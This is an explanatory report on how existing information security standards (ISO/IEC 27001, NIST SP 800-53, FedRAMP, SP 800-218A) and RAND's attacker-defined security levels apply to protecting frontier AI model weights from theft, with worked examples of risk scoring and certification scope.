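# Protecting frontier AI model weights with existing information security standards

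## Model weights, training infrastructure and the four standards

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting these numbers until the output is good enough. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. This makes weights worth stealing, especially those of frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

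Four existing information security standards are relevant to model weights: ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security; NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of safeguards; FedRAMP, the US programme that clears cloud services for federal use; and NIST SP 800-218A, a guide to developing AI models securely. Only SP 800-218A mentions model weights by name. The other three cover information in general, so how much they protect weights depends on how well their general requirements fit an unusual object.

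### What a thief gets, and from where

RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, published a long study on protecting weights from theft, leaving aside training data, source code and architecture (the network's design). Its reasoning was partly economic. The weights are the product of all the computing power, data and engineering that make a model expensive. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival without the weights has to pay for all of that again. A thief with the weights needs the architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These figures are old, but the reasoning depends only on the gap between them.

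Training and running a frontier model puts copies of its weights in several places. Training uses a large cluster of accelerators (GPUs, TPUs and similar chips), and during a run the weights are held in the chips' memory, split across many machines. Because hardware fails during long runs, the cluster regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which training can resume. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of existing standards by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes checkpoints as both the recovery mechanism and "a portable copy of the model". The finished weights are copied to long-term storage, to the machines where staff test and refine the model, and to inference servers, which answer users' requests and keep the weights loaded while the service runs. An attacker who compromises the management plane (the controllers, firmware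 and software that administer all these machines) can reach many copies at once, and the review warns that such a compromise can cascade across a cluster.

### Why weights are not an ordinary secret

A company can make a stolen password worthless by changing it, but nothing a developer does after its model weights are stolen stops the thief's copy from running. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The arrival of better models reduces the commercial loss, but the stolen model keeps all the capabilities it had when it was taken, including any dangerous ones.

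Weights are also very large. RAND assumed that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes and expected them to grow. Their size is the one property that clearly favours the defender, because moving that much data takes time and leaves traces. At a steady gigabit per second, copying a single terabyte takes more than two hours. The architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to memorise.

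However, weights are in use almost all the time. An organisation can keep a rarely needed secret in a safe or on a disconnected disk, but a model that serves paying customers has to be online, and RAND treats this as a serious constraint on how far a developer can isolate it. Most uses of the weights do not involve reading them, since a person who asks the model a question needs only the text it returns. RAND therefore thinks developers can put copy-resistant interfaces between the weights and most of the people and programs that use them, which would be much harder to do for architecture.

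A thief who steals one complete copy of a model's weights gets their full value. A small fragment is worth little because the model will not run properly without the rest, whereas stealing a tenth of a customer database does roughly a tenth of the damage. A developer therefore has to protect every copy of the weights to the same standard, including easily overlooked ones such as a checkpoint from late in a training run, which may be nearly as good as the finished model.

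### The four standards

All four standards deal with controls, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as safeguards that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. Examples include encrypting a disk and checking a new employee's background.

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly publish ISO/IEC 27001. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), requires an organisation to run a security management system. The organisation must assess its risks, choose controls to treat them, compare its choice with a list of 93 controls in an annex, and justify in writing every listed control it leaves out. The American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* outlines how accredited certification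 bodies audit the result and issue a certificate. According to its introduction, the standard serves to assess whether an organisation can meet its own security requirements, so the requirements behind a certificate can be strict or lax.

SP 800-53, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is a catalogue of controls sorted into 20 families, such as access control and personnel security. The 2020 edition is the fifth revision and had a minor release in August 2025. Federal agencies must use the catalogue for their information systems, including those that contractors run for them, and other organisations may use it. Under NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, Standards for Security Categorization* (2004), an agency rates the system, selects controls, puts them in place and assesses them, and an official then authorises the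 system to run if the remaining risk is acceptable. A private AI developer that adopts the catalogue voluntarily receives neither an authorisation nor a certificate.

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, applies the same catalogue to cloud services that federal agencies want to use. It makes its own selections of controls based on SP 800-53, according to the consultancy Petronella's *NIST SP 800-53B*. An independent assessor normally examines the service, and agencies can rely on the resulting authorisation. The terminology is changing, and Knox Systems' vendor guide *FIPS 199* refers to the "Certification Class" that a provider must support. The assessment covers a service for government customers, which need not include the cluster where the developer trained the underlying model.

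SP 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), is the newest and least binding of the four standards. It adds AI-specific recommendations to NIST's general framework for secure software development. Booth and colleagues call it "not a checklist to follow" but a starting point, and they expect organisations to adapt it and drop what does not apply. It sets up no audit and leads to no certificate or authorisation. It covers model development but not deployment or operation, so it has no recommendations for the inference servers where a finished model spends most of its time.

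### Baselines, overlays and crosswalks

SP 800-53 is too long for anyone to apply whole, so NIST publishes baselines, which are sets of controls chosen in advance for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, in a companion volume, SP 800-53B. Under FIPS 199, an agency determines a system's impact level by estimating the harm that would follow if information on the system lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Low means a limited adverse effect, moderate a serious one, and high a severe or catastrophic one. The most sensitive information on a system sets the rating for the whole system, and a high rating on any of the three counts makes the system high-impact.

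Frontier weights should be rated high impact because their theft could cause major financial loss and, for a model that could help someone do serious damage, severe harm to people. NIST's definition of high impact first lists an organisation losing the ability to perform one of its primary functions, but this does not support the rating, since a developer whose weights have been copied can keep working. The rating also does not depend on who the attacker might be, which is the starting point of RAND's scale of security levels.

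An overlay adapts a baseline to one kind of system by adding controls, dropping them, or fixing values that the baseline leaves open. NIST's *Overlay Overview* presents it as a way for a community to agree on a starting set of controls for very specific circumstances. SP 800-82 contains an overlay for industrial control systems. Its guidance on encrypting stored data, reproduced in CSF Tools' online entry *SC-28*, is that operators should encrypt only after verifying that this does not impair the equipment's performance. If a device cannot support encryption, they may move the data to a place that can. General rules are similarly hard to apply to the demanding hardware in AI clusters. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends an overlay for these clusters that starts from the high-impact baseline and documents where AI hardware needs something different.

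A crosswalk is a table that matches the controls of one standard to those of another. A company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate might use one to estimate how much of SP 800-53 it already satisfies. But NIST's *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (2024) points out that many crosswalks link two controls without indicating how they are related. The controls might be equivalent or overlap, or one might be a prerequisite for the other, and the reader has to check both texts to find out. NIST publishes its own mapping between SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001:2022 and warns readers not to assume equivalence from the tables alone.

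### One safeguard, four standards

Suppose a developer saves checkpoints to a storage system every few hours and wants to know whether each standard obliges it to encrypt them.

Of the four standards, SP 800-53 comes closest to explicitly requiring encryption of stored weights. Control SC-28 covers stored data, and its enhancement SC-28(1) requires encryption or a similar cryptographic mechanism against unauthorised disclosure and modification. The moderate and high baselines include this enhancement, but the low baseline does not. Each organisation specifies which information to protect and which components or media the requirement covers. Specifying "model weights, including all checkpoints" and "all training storage" creates a strong requirement, but an organisation that specifies only "customer records" can comply with SC-28(1) while leaving its checkpoints unencrypted.

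The nearest control in ISO/IEC 27001 is 8.24, which requires an organisation to define and implement "rules for the effective use of cryptography", including key management. The control does not itself require encryption of stored data, so whether checkpoints are encrypted depends on the organisation's risk assessment and the rules that follow from it. A good auditor should object if a frontier developer's risk assessment overlooks its weights, but this safeguard depends on the auditor knowing what a checkpoint is.

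FedRAMP draws its controls from SP 800-53, so a service whose baseline includes SC-28(1) must meet the same requirement, with the same parameters to fill in. FedRAMP adds an outside assessor who checks how the provider filled them in. The assessor examines the cloud service being offered and may never look at checkpoints on a separate training cluster.

Task PS.1.3 of SP 800-218A is to protect all model weights from unauthorised access and modification. Booth and colleagues give it high priority and recommend further measures in proportion to the risk, listing encryption first, then cryptographic hashes, digital signatures, multi-party authorisation and air-gapped environments. The task specifies what to protect, so the developer does not have to define it, but no one holds the developer to account for doing nothing.

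### Four ways a requirement can fit

The encryption example suggests a test for any requirement in these standards. Set against model weights, a requirement may:

- Fit as written. PS.1.3 names weights and needs no interpretation.
- Fit once someone fills in its blanks. SC-28(1) is the standard case. ISO/IEC 27001's control 8.24 belongs here too, although its blank is the size of a whole policy.
- Fit in name only. The organisation can comply to the letter and the weights are hardly any safer. ISO/IEC 27001 requires monitoring of networks for anomalous behaviour, for instance, but the Foundation for American Innovation found that the usual inspection points do not exist in accelerator fabrics, the fast internal networks that join the chips. A developer can monitor the edge of its cluster, satisfy the wording, and see nothing of the traffic inside.
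- Have no counterpart at all. None of the four standards sets a security level by the attacker that a system should withstand.

Sorting requirements this way takes some judgement, mostly to distinguish those with blanks that an organisation can usefully fill from those that fit weights in name only. A fair test is whether the weights would be harder to steal if a diligent developer filled in every blank with them in mind. The answer can differ between copies of the same weights. NIST defines information at rest as information that is neither in process nor in transit, so SC-28(1), properly filled in, protects a checkpoint on a disk but not the same weights once an accelerator has loaded them.

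## Security levels defined by the attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), provides the kind of scale that the four standards lack. It sorts attackers into five tiers and lists the ways they could steal weights. The researchers asked experts how likely each method was to work, and used the answers to assign safeguards to five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level should withstand attackers in the tier with the same number.

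### Five tiers of attacker

RAND calls its tiers "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5. Each describes the people, time and money behind an operation.

| Tier | Comparable to | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; strong groups on low-priority targets |
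| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider | $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year, with state resources | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, for years, with state infrastructure | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their few top priorities |

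Each tier includes the capabilities of the tiers below it. The attackers in the last column are examples, and the same group can appear in more than one row depending on how hard it tries. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

OC3 combines criminal groups, which have money and tools but start outside the company, with senior researchers, who have few resources but may already work with the weights. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment. The defenses overlap only in part, so SL3 has to include both sets.

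AI may let many more people reach the higher tiers without any change to the definitions. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources, a point made in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* while arguing for a national security programme. RAND defines a tier by comparison, so an amateur whose AI agents do the work of ten professionals has mounted an OC3 operation.

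### From attacks to safeguards

RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Each vector is a distinct way to get closer to the weights or get them out. Four categories are conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are AI-specific attacks (such as reconstructing a model from its answers), indirect access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. RAND included a vector if it found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for unpublished cases.

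The experts then scored how feasible each attack vector was for each tier of attacker, from 1 to 5. The score represents the chance that a single operation succeeds against a hypothetical average technology company with SL1 protections. A score of 1 means at most 20%, 5 means more than 80%, and each score in between covers 20 percentage points. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker get the weights, even if other steps remain.

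A safeguard against an attack vector belongs at the lowest security level whose attacker tier scores above 1 on that vector. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so defences against it start at SL3. Training an agent to win a job at the company scores 1 for the first three tiers and 3 for OC4, so defences against it start at SL4.

Under this rule, SL1 covers ten of the 38 vectors in RAND's table. SL2 adds five, SL3 fourteen, SL4 eight and SL5 one, a military takeover of the facility. The table has nine vectors that only OC4 or OC5 could manage, compared with eight in RAND's main text and about a dozen in its summary.

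The count matters for SL5, because the rule alone produces almost nothing at that level. Some scores rise between OC4 and OC5 (from 2 to 4 for digital access to networks with no outside connection), which is a reason to strengthen existing defences. But RAND decided how strong to make them through rounds of consultation with experts. It acknowledges that its benchmarks (the lists of measures for each level) are informed by expert insight and not directly implied by the scores.

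RAND's methods chapter reports interviews with 32 experts: six government security specialists, six from the security industry, eight security staff and six other senior staff from frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. The conclusion gives the total as 31, and the difference isn't explained. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors, and RAND calls each score a "center of mass" of opinion because some people gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND also overruled experts where evidence contradicted them, for instance when someone called an attack infeasible for a kind of attacker that had already carried it out.

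A larger limitation is that the scores assume a poorly defended victim. They show who could break into an ordinary company, which helps to identify the defences a developer needs, but no one scored whether a system with every SL4 measure in place would stop an OC4 operation. RAND's later work partly addresses this. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with twenty experts to apply the scheme to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. They compared the perceived strength of attackers with the perceived strength of the safeguards and used the gaps to adjust the levels. The comparison still rests on opinion, but it does consider whether the safeguards are strong enough to stop the attackers.

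### What each level takes from existing standards

Each of RAND's security levels from SL2 up includes an existing security standard or its equivalent, usually as one item in a long list of requirements. SL1 to SL4 also each require one of the four grades of the Zero Trust Maturity Model, a US government guide to building networks that don't trust a user or device just for being inside. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 must also meet the requirements of SL1 to SL3.

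SL2 has about forty requirements. One is NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a general framework for how an organisation writes and maintains software, which SP 800-218A extends to AI. Most of the protection for the weights comes from other requirements. Weights must stay on servers and never on laptops, and staff must use a hardware security key for each sensitive interaction or after a short interval, such as 60 seconds. The company must either prevent stray copies or regularly search its network for them. An accredited outside firm must also test the system.

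For SL3, RAND names SP 800-171, a NIST publication for contractors that hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive government information that is not classified. NIST derived the publication's requirements from the moderate baseline of SP 800-53. RAND also expected to add Level 3 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the US Department of Defense's scheme for checking its contractors, once the department had finished it. The final rule came out in October 2024, after RAND's study.

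SP 800-171 controls who may see protected information, but SL3 also stops authorised staff from reading the weights directly. They work through a vetted software interface, in an environment that restricts output, or on an isolated network. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work internally, don't meet this requirement because they give full access to the weights. It suggests limiting output-limited access to 100 people, direct access on an isolated network to 50, and the ability to make copies to 20. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, each strong enough to hold if the other fails completely.

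SL4 includes the controls that FedRAMP requires for high-impact systems, though the developer does not have to obtain the authorisation itself. The measures around them are much stricter:

- Weights stay in physically separate set-ups, with hardware-enforced limits on how much data can leave.
- All traffic in and out passes through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code.
- Where the technology allows, the weights are readable only inside a protected region of the chip (confidential computing).
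- The security team has about 100 people, at least ten of them with hands-on experience of state attackers.
- Four independent layers of security replace the two at SL3.

RAND suspected that cloud providers' standard services could not meet the isolation requirement. A provider could therefore hold the FedRAMP authorisation that SL4 refers to and still be unable to host an SL4 system.

SL5 requires protection equivalent to the US government's for Top Secret information in its most restricted compartments (TS/SCI), again without official accreditation. Those rules suit information that a few cleared people read in a secure room, not a model that serves customers, so RAND proposed two arrangements. Training and research would take place on a completely isolated network, while the public service would run on tamper-resistant devices that hold the weights and can run or adjust the model but never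 output the weights. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind. The specification also asks for an enclosure at Security Level 6 of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, apparently by mistake, since the standard's scale stops at 4.

SL5 also adds eight independent layers of security, armed guards, and encryption keys that no one can recover if they are lost. RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5.

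### Impact levels and attacker tiers

The standards that RAND names at SL3, SL4 and SL5 are ranked by how much harm a breach could cause. SP 800-171 derives from the moderate baseline, FedRAMP High applies to high-impact systems, and the US government classifies information as Top Secret if its disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. RAND uses this ranking as a rough proxy for the attacker's strength. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, since the most damaging secrets tend to attract the strongest attackers.

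FIPS 199 rates a system by the harm a security failure could cause, while attacker-defined levels rate it by the attackers it can stop. Two systems with the same impact rating can therefore need different security levels. A hospital system whose failure could kill patients and a cluster that holds frontier weights are both high-impact under FIPS 199, so both start from the same baseline. But the hospital mostly has to stop criminals who want a ransom, while the AI developer may have to stop an intelligence service that is willing to spend a year placing an employee. The baseline does not include the extra protections the developer would need, because NIST leaves defenses against advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers, usually state-backed, who stay inside a system for months or years) for organizations to add when they tailor the baseline.

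FIPS 199 also has no higher rating for more dangerous models. Frontier model weights already belong in its highest impact level, so next year's model would get the same rating even if its theft would be far more dangerous.

Attacker tiers, in turn, do not show whether a model is worth protecting. RAND left that decision open, noting that it depends on what the model can do, whether its abilities threaten national security, and whether others can get comparable abilities elsewhere. A developer therefore needs both scales. An estimate of harm helps it decide which attackers it must stop, and the attacker tier then determines which safeguards to build.

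### Older scales that also start from the attacker

Some established security standards outside these four do grade attackers. The clearest example is ISA/IEC 62443, a series for industrial control systems. RAND mentions it in passing as a framework that is concrete because it covers a narrow kind of system, but does not discuss how its levels work.

ISA/IEC 62443 has four security levels above zero. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations. Level 2 protects against deliberate attacks that use simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation. Level 3 protects against attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to industrial systems and moderate motivation. Level 4 protects against attackers with the same means and skills but extended resources and high motivation. RAND's scheme, which came years later, uses recognisably the same idea.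 The ISA/IEC series also distinguishes between the level an operator wants, the level a component can provide and the level the installed system reaches, which RAND's scheme does less formally.

The two schemes still differ substantially. ISA/IEC 62443 describes attackers with adjectives, while RAND gives headcounts and budgets. The top level of ISA/IEC 62443 also does not separate a state's routine operations from its top-priority ones, which are the hardest to defend frontier weights against. Its requirements fit factories and power plants. Both schemes abbreviate their levels to "SL", so a supplier that advertises SL4 equipment may mean something quite different from what an AI developer needs.

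Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating security products, also grades attackers. Evaluators rate the "attack potential" needed to defeat a product by adding up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity for access to it and equipment that an attack requires. They then try to break the product at the chosen level. The highest level assumes an attacker with high attack potential. RAND's benchmarks include testing by outside teams, but no comparable procedure for deciding whether a system has reached its level. Common Criteria evaluates products such as smart cards, and it cannot show whether the company that runs them would notice a bribed engineer. It might suit the tamper-resistant devices that RAND wants for SL5, but not a whole AI developer.

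NIST wrote SP 800-172 as a supplement to SP 800-171, specifically to counter advanced persistent threats, and organised it around resisting entry, limiting damage and continuing to operate under attack. Because it addresses only this type of attacker, it offers no way to choose between stronger and weaker opponents. CMMC Level 3 combines the 110 requirements of SP 800-171 with 24 taken from SP 800-172.

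The Department of Defense and RAND rate CMMC Level 3 differently. The department designed it to protect information from advanced persistent threats, which usually means states. RAND expected it to be useful against "persistent nonstate actors" and put it at the third of five levels. If RAND is right, a contractor that passes the department's most demanding assessment would probably still need stronger security to defend against states.

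What RAND added, then, is a longer scale with explicit sizes for the attackers, and a list of safeguards designed for one asset.

### Disagreements about the upper levels

RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they disagreed about details, with some wanting slightly more and others slightly less. Above SL3, they disagreed about what was possible at all. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

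If SL3 is enough, a developer that builds SL4 slows its research and rebuilds its data centres unnecessarily. If nothing hinders OC5, no one can deliver SL5, and a company or government might train a dangerous model because it trusts the label. RAND aimed for compromises where expert feedback conflicted, and its definition of SL5 reflects the doubt. It describes SL1 to SL4 systems as ones that can "likely thwart" their attackers, but an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

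Public evidence is unlikely to settle the argument. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Statistics on known breaches therefore understate what states can do, and people who know about the secret cases cannot share their evidence. RAND concluded that its assessments may well underestimate the threat.

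The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Experts differed widely on how much these measures would help and how much harm they would do. For example, some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND proposed both reducing access and making the remaining access safer through restricted interfaces, which start at SL3.

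The experts did strongly agree that every level should have modern, well-run security infrastructure and that confidential computing was the next strategic step, although RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technology was not ready for production.

### Do written levels confuse security with policy?

Some people with experience of formal security work object to the whole approach. They argue that documents defining security levels tend to equate security with enforcing a policy. Even perfect enforcement would not help if the policy overlooked something, and no one knows how to write a complete policy against an attacker with methods the public has never seen. They also describe a familiar pattern in which experts say that only one expensive measure will give the desired assurance, and the organisation adopts something cheaper and calls it equivalent.

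RAND's scheme partly addresses this problem by defining each level separately from its list of security measures. SL4 means that a system can probably withstand most OC4 operations. The benchmark is the experts' estimate of the minimum needed to reach that level, and RAND says that it is neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The lists also include tests of the defences. From SL3, an elite outside team attacks the system with employee credentials and access to its code, and the failure of one independent layer counts as a failure of the system's security. At SL4, staff and software repeatedly try to smuggle data out. RAND also says that without levels, organisations that define their own requirements can reach "wildly different conceptions" of robust security.

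This reply works for the definitions but is weaker in practice. Nobody can observe whether a system would withstand an OC5 operation, and the absence of a known theft proves little, so a customer, regulator or board verifying an SL4 claim will check the list. RAND's wording also leaves room for substitutes, with phrases such as "or equivalent" at SL3 and "commensurate with" at SL4. RAND doesn't attach a probability or time period to "thwart" either. One supporter of strong security may take it to mean an 80 to 90% chance that a top-priority operation fails over two years. A sceptic may think this is impossible for any file in constant use, yet both could describe the same system as SL5.

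### How organisations use the levels in 2026

The levels have spread mainly as shared terms for commitments and engineering goals. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a set of protocols for severe risks from its models, reached version 3.1 in April. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this version raises the security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. The change partly answers Nevo's earlier criticism that SL2 would stop neither insiders nor organised criminals. RAND places both groups in OC3, the category of attackers that SL3 is meant to stop, so Google now aims to stop SL3's attackers under a different label. That label does not show how much of the SL3 benchmark Google intends to adopt.

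Anthropic uses a higher level, but as a target for the whole industry. Version 3 of its safety policy names RAND's SL4 in its recommendations to other developers, according to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic now thinks some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, and gives a RAND security level as an example. This is a sign that AI companies see the upper levels as expensive.

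Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND have also extended the scheme. They kept the five attacker tiers, renamed the original scale "weight security levels", and added separate "insight security levels" for algorithmic know-how. A developer could reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights. The researchers call the framework descriptive because it helps an organisation work out what protection against a given attacker would involve, but doesn't tell it which attacker to defend against.

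Most of the engineering work concerns SL5. Nevo argued that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states, and proposed that the US government build small pilot sites before full-scale data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* offers a design for sites that only run finished models. They would use one-way data links and formal proofs for critical components, but would have limited connectivity and fixed software. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to develop a technical roadmap and a standard for SL5, with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, chip suppliers and data centre operators. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first public version of such a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*,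 in May 2026. It takes its name and its definition of the attacker from RAND's scale.

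## ISO/IEC 27001: a certified security management system

RAND's scale defines security levels by the attackers they should stop, whereas ISO/IEC 27001 leaves each organisation to set its own security requirements. How well a certified system protects model weights therefore depends almost entirely on the scope, acceptable risk and controls the organisation chooses.

### From scope to audit

Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 27001 are mandatory, and an organisation that claims conformity cannot leave any of them out. They describe a cycle:

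1. The organisation sets the scope of its information security management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes it uses to manage security. It has to consider how its work depends on other organisations, such as a cloud provider, and put the scope in writing.
2. It decides which risks it is willing to accept. It then identifies what could go wrong with the information in scope, names an owner for each risk, and estimates the consequences and the "realistic likelihood".
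3. It compares each risk with its criteria and chooses controls for those that need treatment. The controls can come from any source, but it must check them against the list in Annex A in case it has missed something.
4. It writes a Statement of Applicability. This document lists the necessary controls, the reason for each, whether the organisation has implemented it, and the reason for leaving out any control in Annex A. The risk owners approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains.
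5. It measures the results, audits itself, reports to top management and corrects what failed. It repeats the risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever someone proposes a significant change.

A new model with more dangerous capabilities should count as a significant change, but the organisation makes that judgement.

Certification is optional. Salesforce's *ISO 27001* describes the usual cycle as a three-year certificate with a shorter audit every year. Certification bodies follow a separate standard, ISO/IEC 27006-1. According to CQI's *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification*, audits consider the boundary of the system, the risk assessment, and whether the risk decisions match the treatment plan and the Statement of Applicability. Auditors may also review documents for a sample of the controls. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022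 Comparison*, organisations had until 31 October 2025 to move to the 2022 edition, so a current certificate should refer to that edition.

### Annex A and ISO/IEC 27002

Annex A contains 37 organisational controls, 8 about people, 14 physical and 34 technological. Most are a single sentence. ISO/IEC 27002 contains the same controls with guidance on implementing them, and uses "should" where Annex A uses "shall". Auditors certify companies against ISO/IEC 27001, so a company can pass without following the guidance in ISO/IEC 27002.

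Annex A has a control for access to source code (8.4) but none for model weights. The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed standards including ISO/IEC 27001 and lists the failure to define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data among their main gaps. A developer can close this gap itself by entering the weights in its asset inventory (5.9) and giving them its highest classification (5.12).

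Several of the standard's general controls are useful for protecting model weights. Control 8.10 requires an organisation to delete information it no longer needs, which would apply to old checkpoints. Control 8.18 restricts utility programs that can override other controls, which might include many tools for debugging models. Control 8.13 requires backups, but every backup of the weights is another copy to protect.

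Annex A comes closest to RAND's approach in control 5.7, which requires an organisation to collect and analyse information about threats. A developer could use this control to study how intelligence services steal data.

### A worked example: theft by a state

Suppose a developer includes its training cluster, checkpoint storage and inference servers in the scope of its management system. It lists the weights of its best model as an asset and makes the head of research their owner. One risk it identifies is that a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights.

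The standard prescribes no scoring method, so the developer creates its own. It scores consequences and likelihood from 1 to 5, multiplies them, and treats every risk that scores above 8. Theft of the weights would be irreversible, so the consequence is 5. The security team puts the likelihood at 3, which gives a score of 15. The team expects the planned controls to lower the likelihood to 2, for a score of 10. The developer has to add controls or change its criteria so that a senior executive can accept a 10.

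The likelihood score is the weak point of this calculation. If someone scores it at 1 because the developer has never caught a state in its network, the total is 5 and the developer can leave the risk untreated. But a clean record is poor evidence of low likelihood, because many state attacks stay secret. The standard requires assessments to give "consistent, valid and comparable results", so an auditor can ask for the reasoning behind the 1, but the standard doesn't provide a better score.

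If the developer keeps the higher score, its treatment plan might contain the following:

| Control | What Annex A requires | What the developer could commit to |
|---|---|---|
| Access (5.15, 8.3) | Rules for physical and logical access, and restrictions that follow them | Researchers query models through an interface; a short list of named people can copy weights; the owner reviews the list every month |
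| Encryption (8.24) | Rules for the use of cryptography and for managing keys | Storage systems encrypt every checkpoint; storage administrators do not hold the keys |
| Suppliers (5.19 to 5.23) | Processes for managing supplier risk, agreed security requirements, regular review, and rules for cloud services | The cloud provider's staff cannot read the weights; the provider reports intrusions and firmware changes |
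| Data leakage prevention (8.12) | Measures on systems, networks and devices that handle sensitive information | Weights sit on networks with a fixed cap on outgoing data; large transfers need two people's approval |

The commitments in the last column are much more specific than the standard requires. A real Statement of Applicability can be brief. In Visma Verzuim's *Statement of Applicability ISO 27001:2022* (2025), the entry for access rights contains the text of the control, the word "Yes", the justification "Risk Assessment, contractual obligation" and the status "Control implemented". The developer could write entries like this for all four rows and keep the detail in internal policies. An outsider who obtained the document would learn that the developer has rules on cryptography, but not whether it encrypts its checkpoints.

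Control 5.20 requires the developer to agree on security requirements with each supplier, but the Foundation for American Innovation points out that few companies make the key AI hardware, which weakens the buyer's position. If a chip maker refuses to open its firmware to inspection, the developer can record the risk, accept it and still pass the audit.

The data leakage prevention control leaves the most room for weak measures. Software that scans outgoing emails for credit card numbers and a hardware limit on traffic leaving the cluster both count, but only the hardware limit would do much to stop someone from copying terabytes of weights.

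### How two certified firms can differ

Suppose two AI developers have ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. Firm A's certificate covers the whole company, while Firm B's covers only its chat service for businesses. Firm B's risk assessment concentrates on customers' conversations because that is what its customers ask about. Firm B trains its models on a cluster outside the certificate's scope, so no auditor has to visit the cluster, and the firm could leave its checkpoints there unencrypted without violating the standard.

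Firms with identical scopes can also differ in their controls, because each firm's management decides how much risk is acceptable and which controls are necessary. The rules for certification bodies list "retaining the risk by informed choice" as one way to treat a risk (ISO/IEC, 2024). *ISO/IEC 27001:2022*, a commentary by IsecT, which runs a reference site on these standards, gives the example of a company that decides to do without antivirus software. Auditors may well challenge that decision, but if the analysis behind it is sound, they cannot refuse a certificate for that reason alone.

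Auditors place some limits on this freedom. They examine the boundary, so a developer that certified a model service but excluded the inference servers behind it would have to justify the exclusion. They would probably also question a risk assessment that omitted the company's most valuable asset. These checks work best against omissions and poor reasoning, and are much weaker against a firm that considered theft by a state, judged it unlikely and documented the judgement properly.

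A firm can also use this freedom to choose stricter controls. *New ISO 27001:2022 key changes*, by the certification body DQS, confirms that organisations may add measures from sources other than Annex A. A developer could adopt RAND's whole SL3 list as its necessary controls and enter each item in its Statement of Applicability. Its auditors could then check specific commitments about protecting weights.

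### What developers' certificates reveal

Frontier developers publish their certificates mainly for business customers, and the scopes reflect this. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* describes a certificate for the management system behind its API (the interface other companies' software uses to access its models), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, also lists ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Teachers and the coding assistant Codex as within scope. Every entry is a product, and training clusters, research systems and checkpoint storage do not appear.

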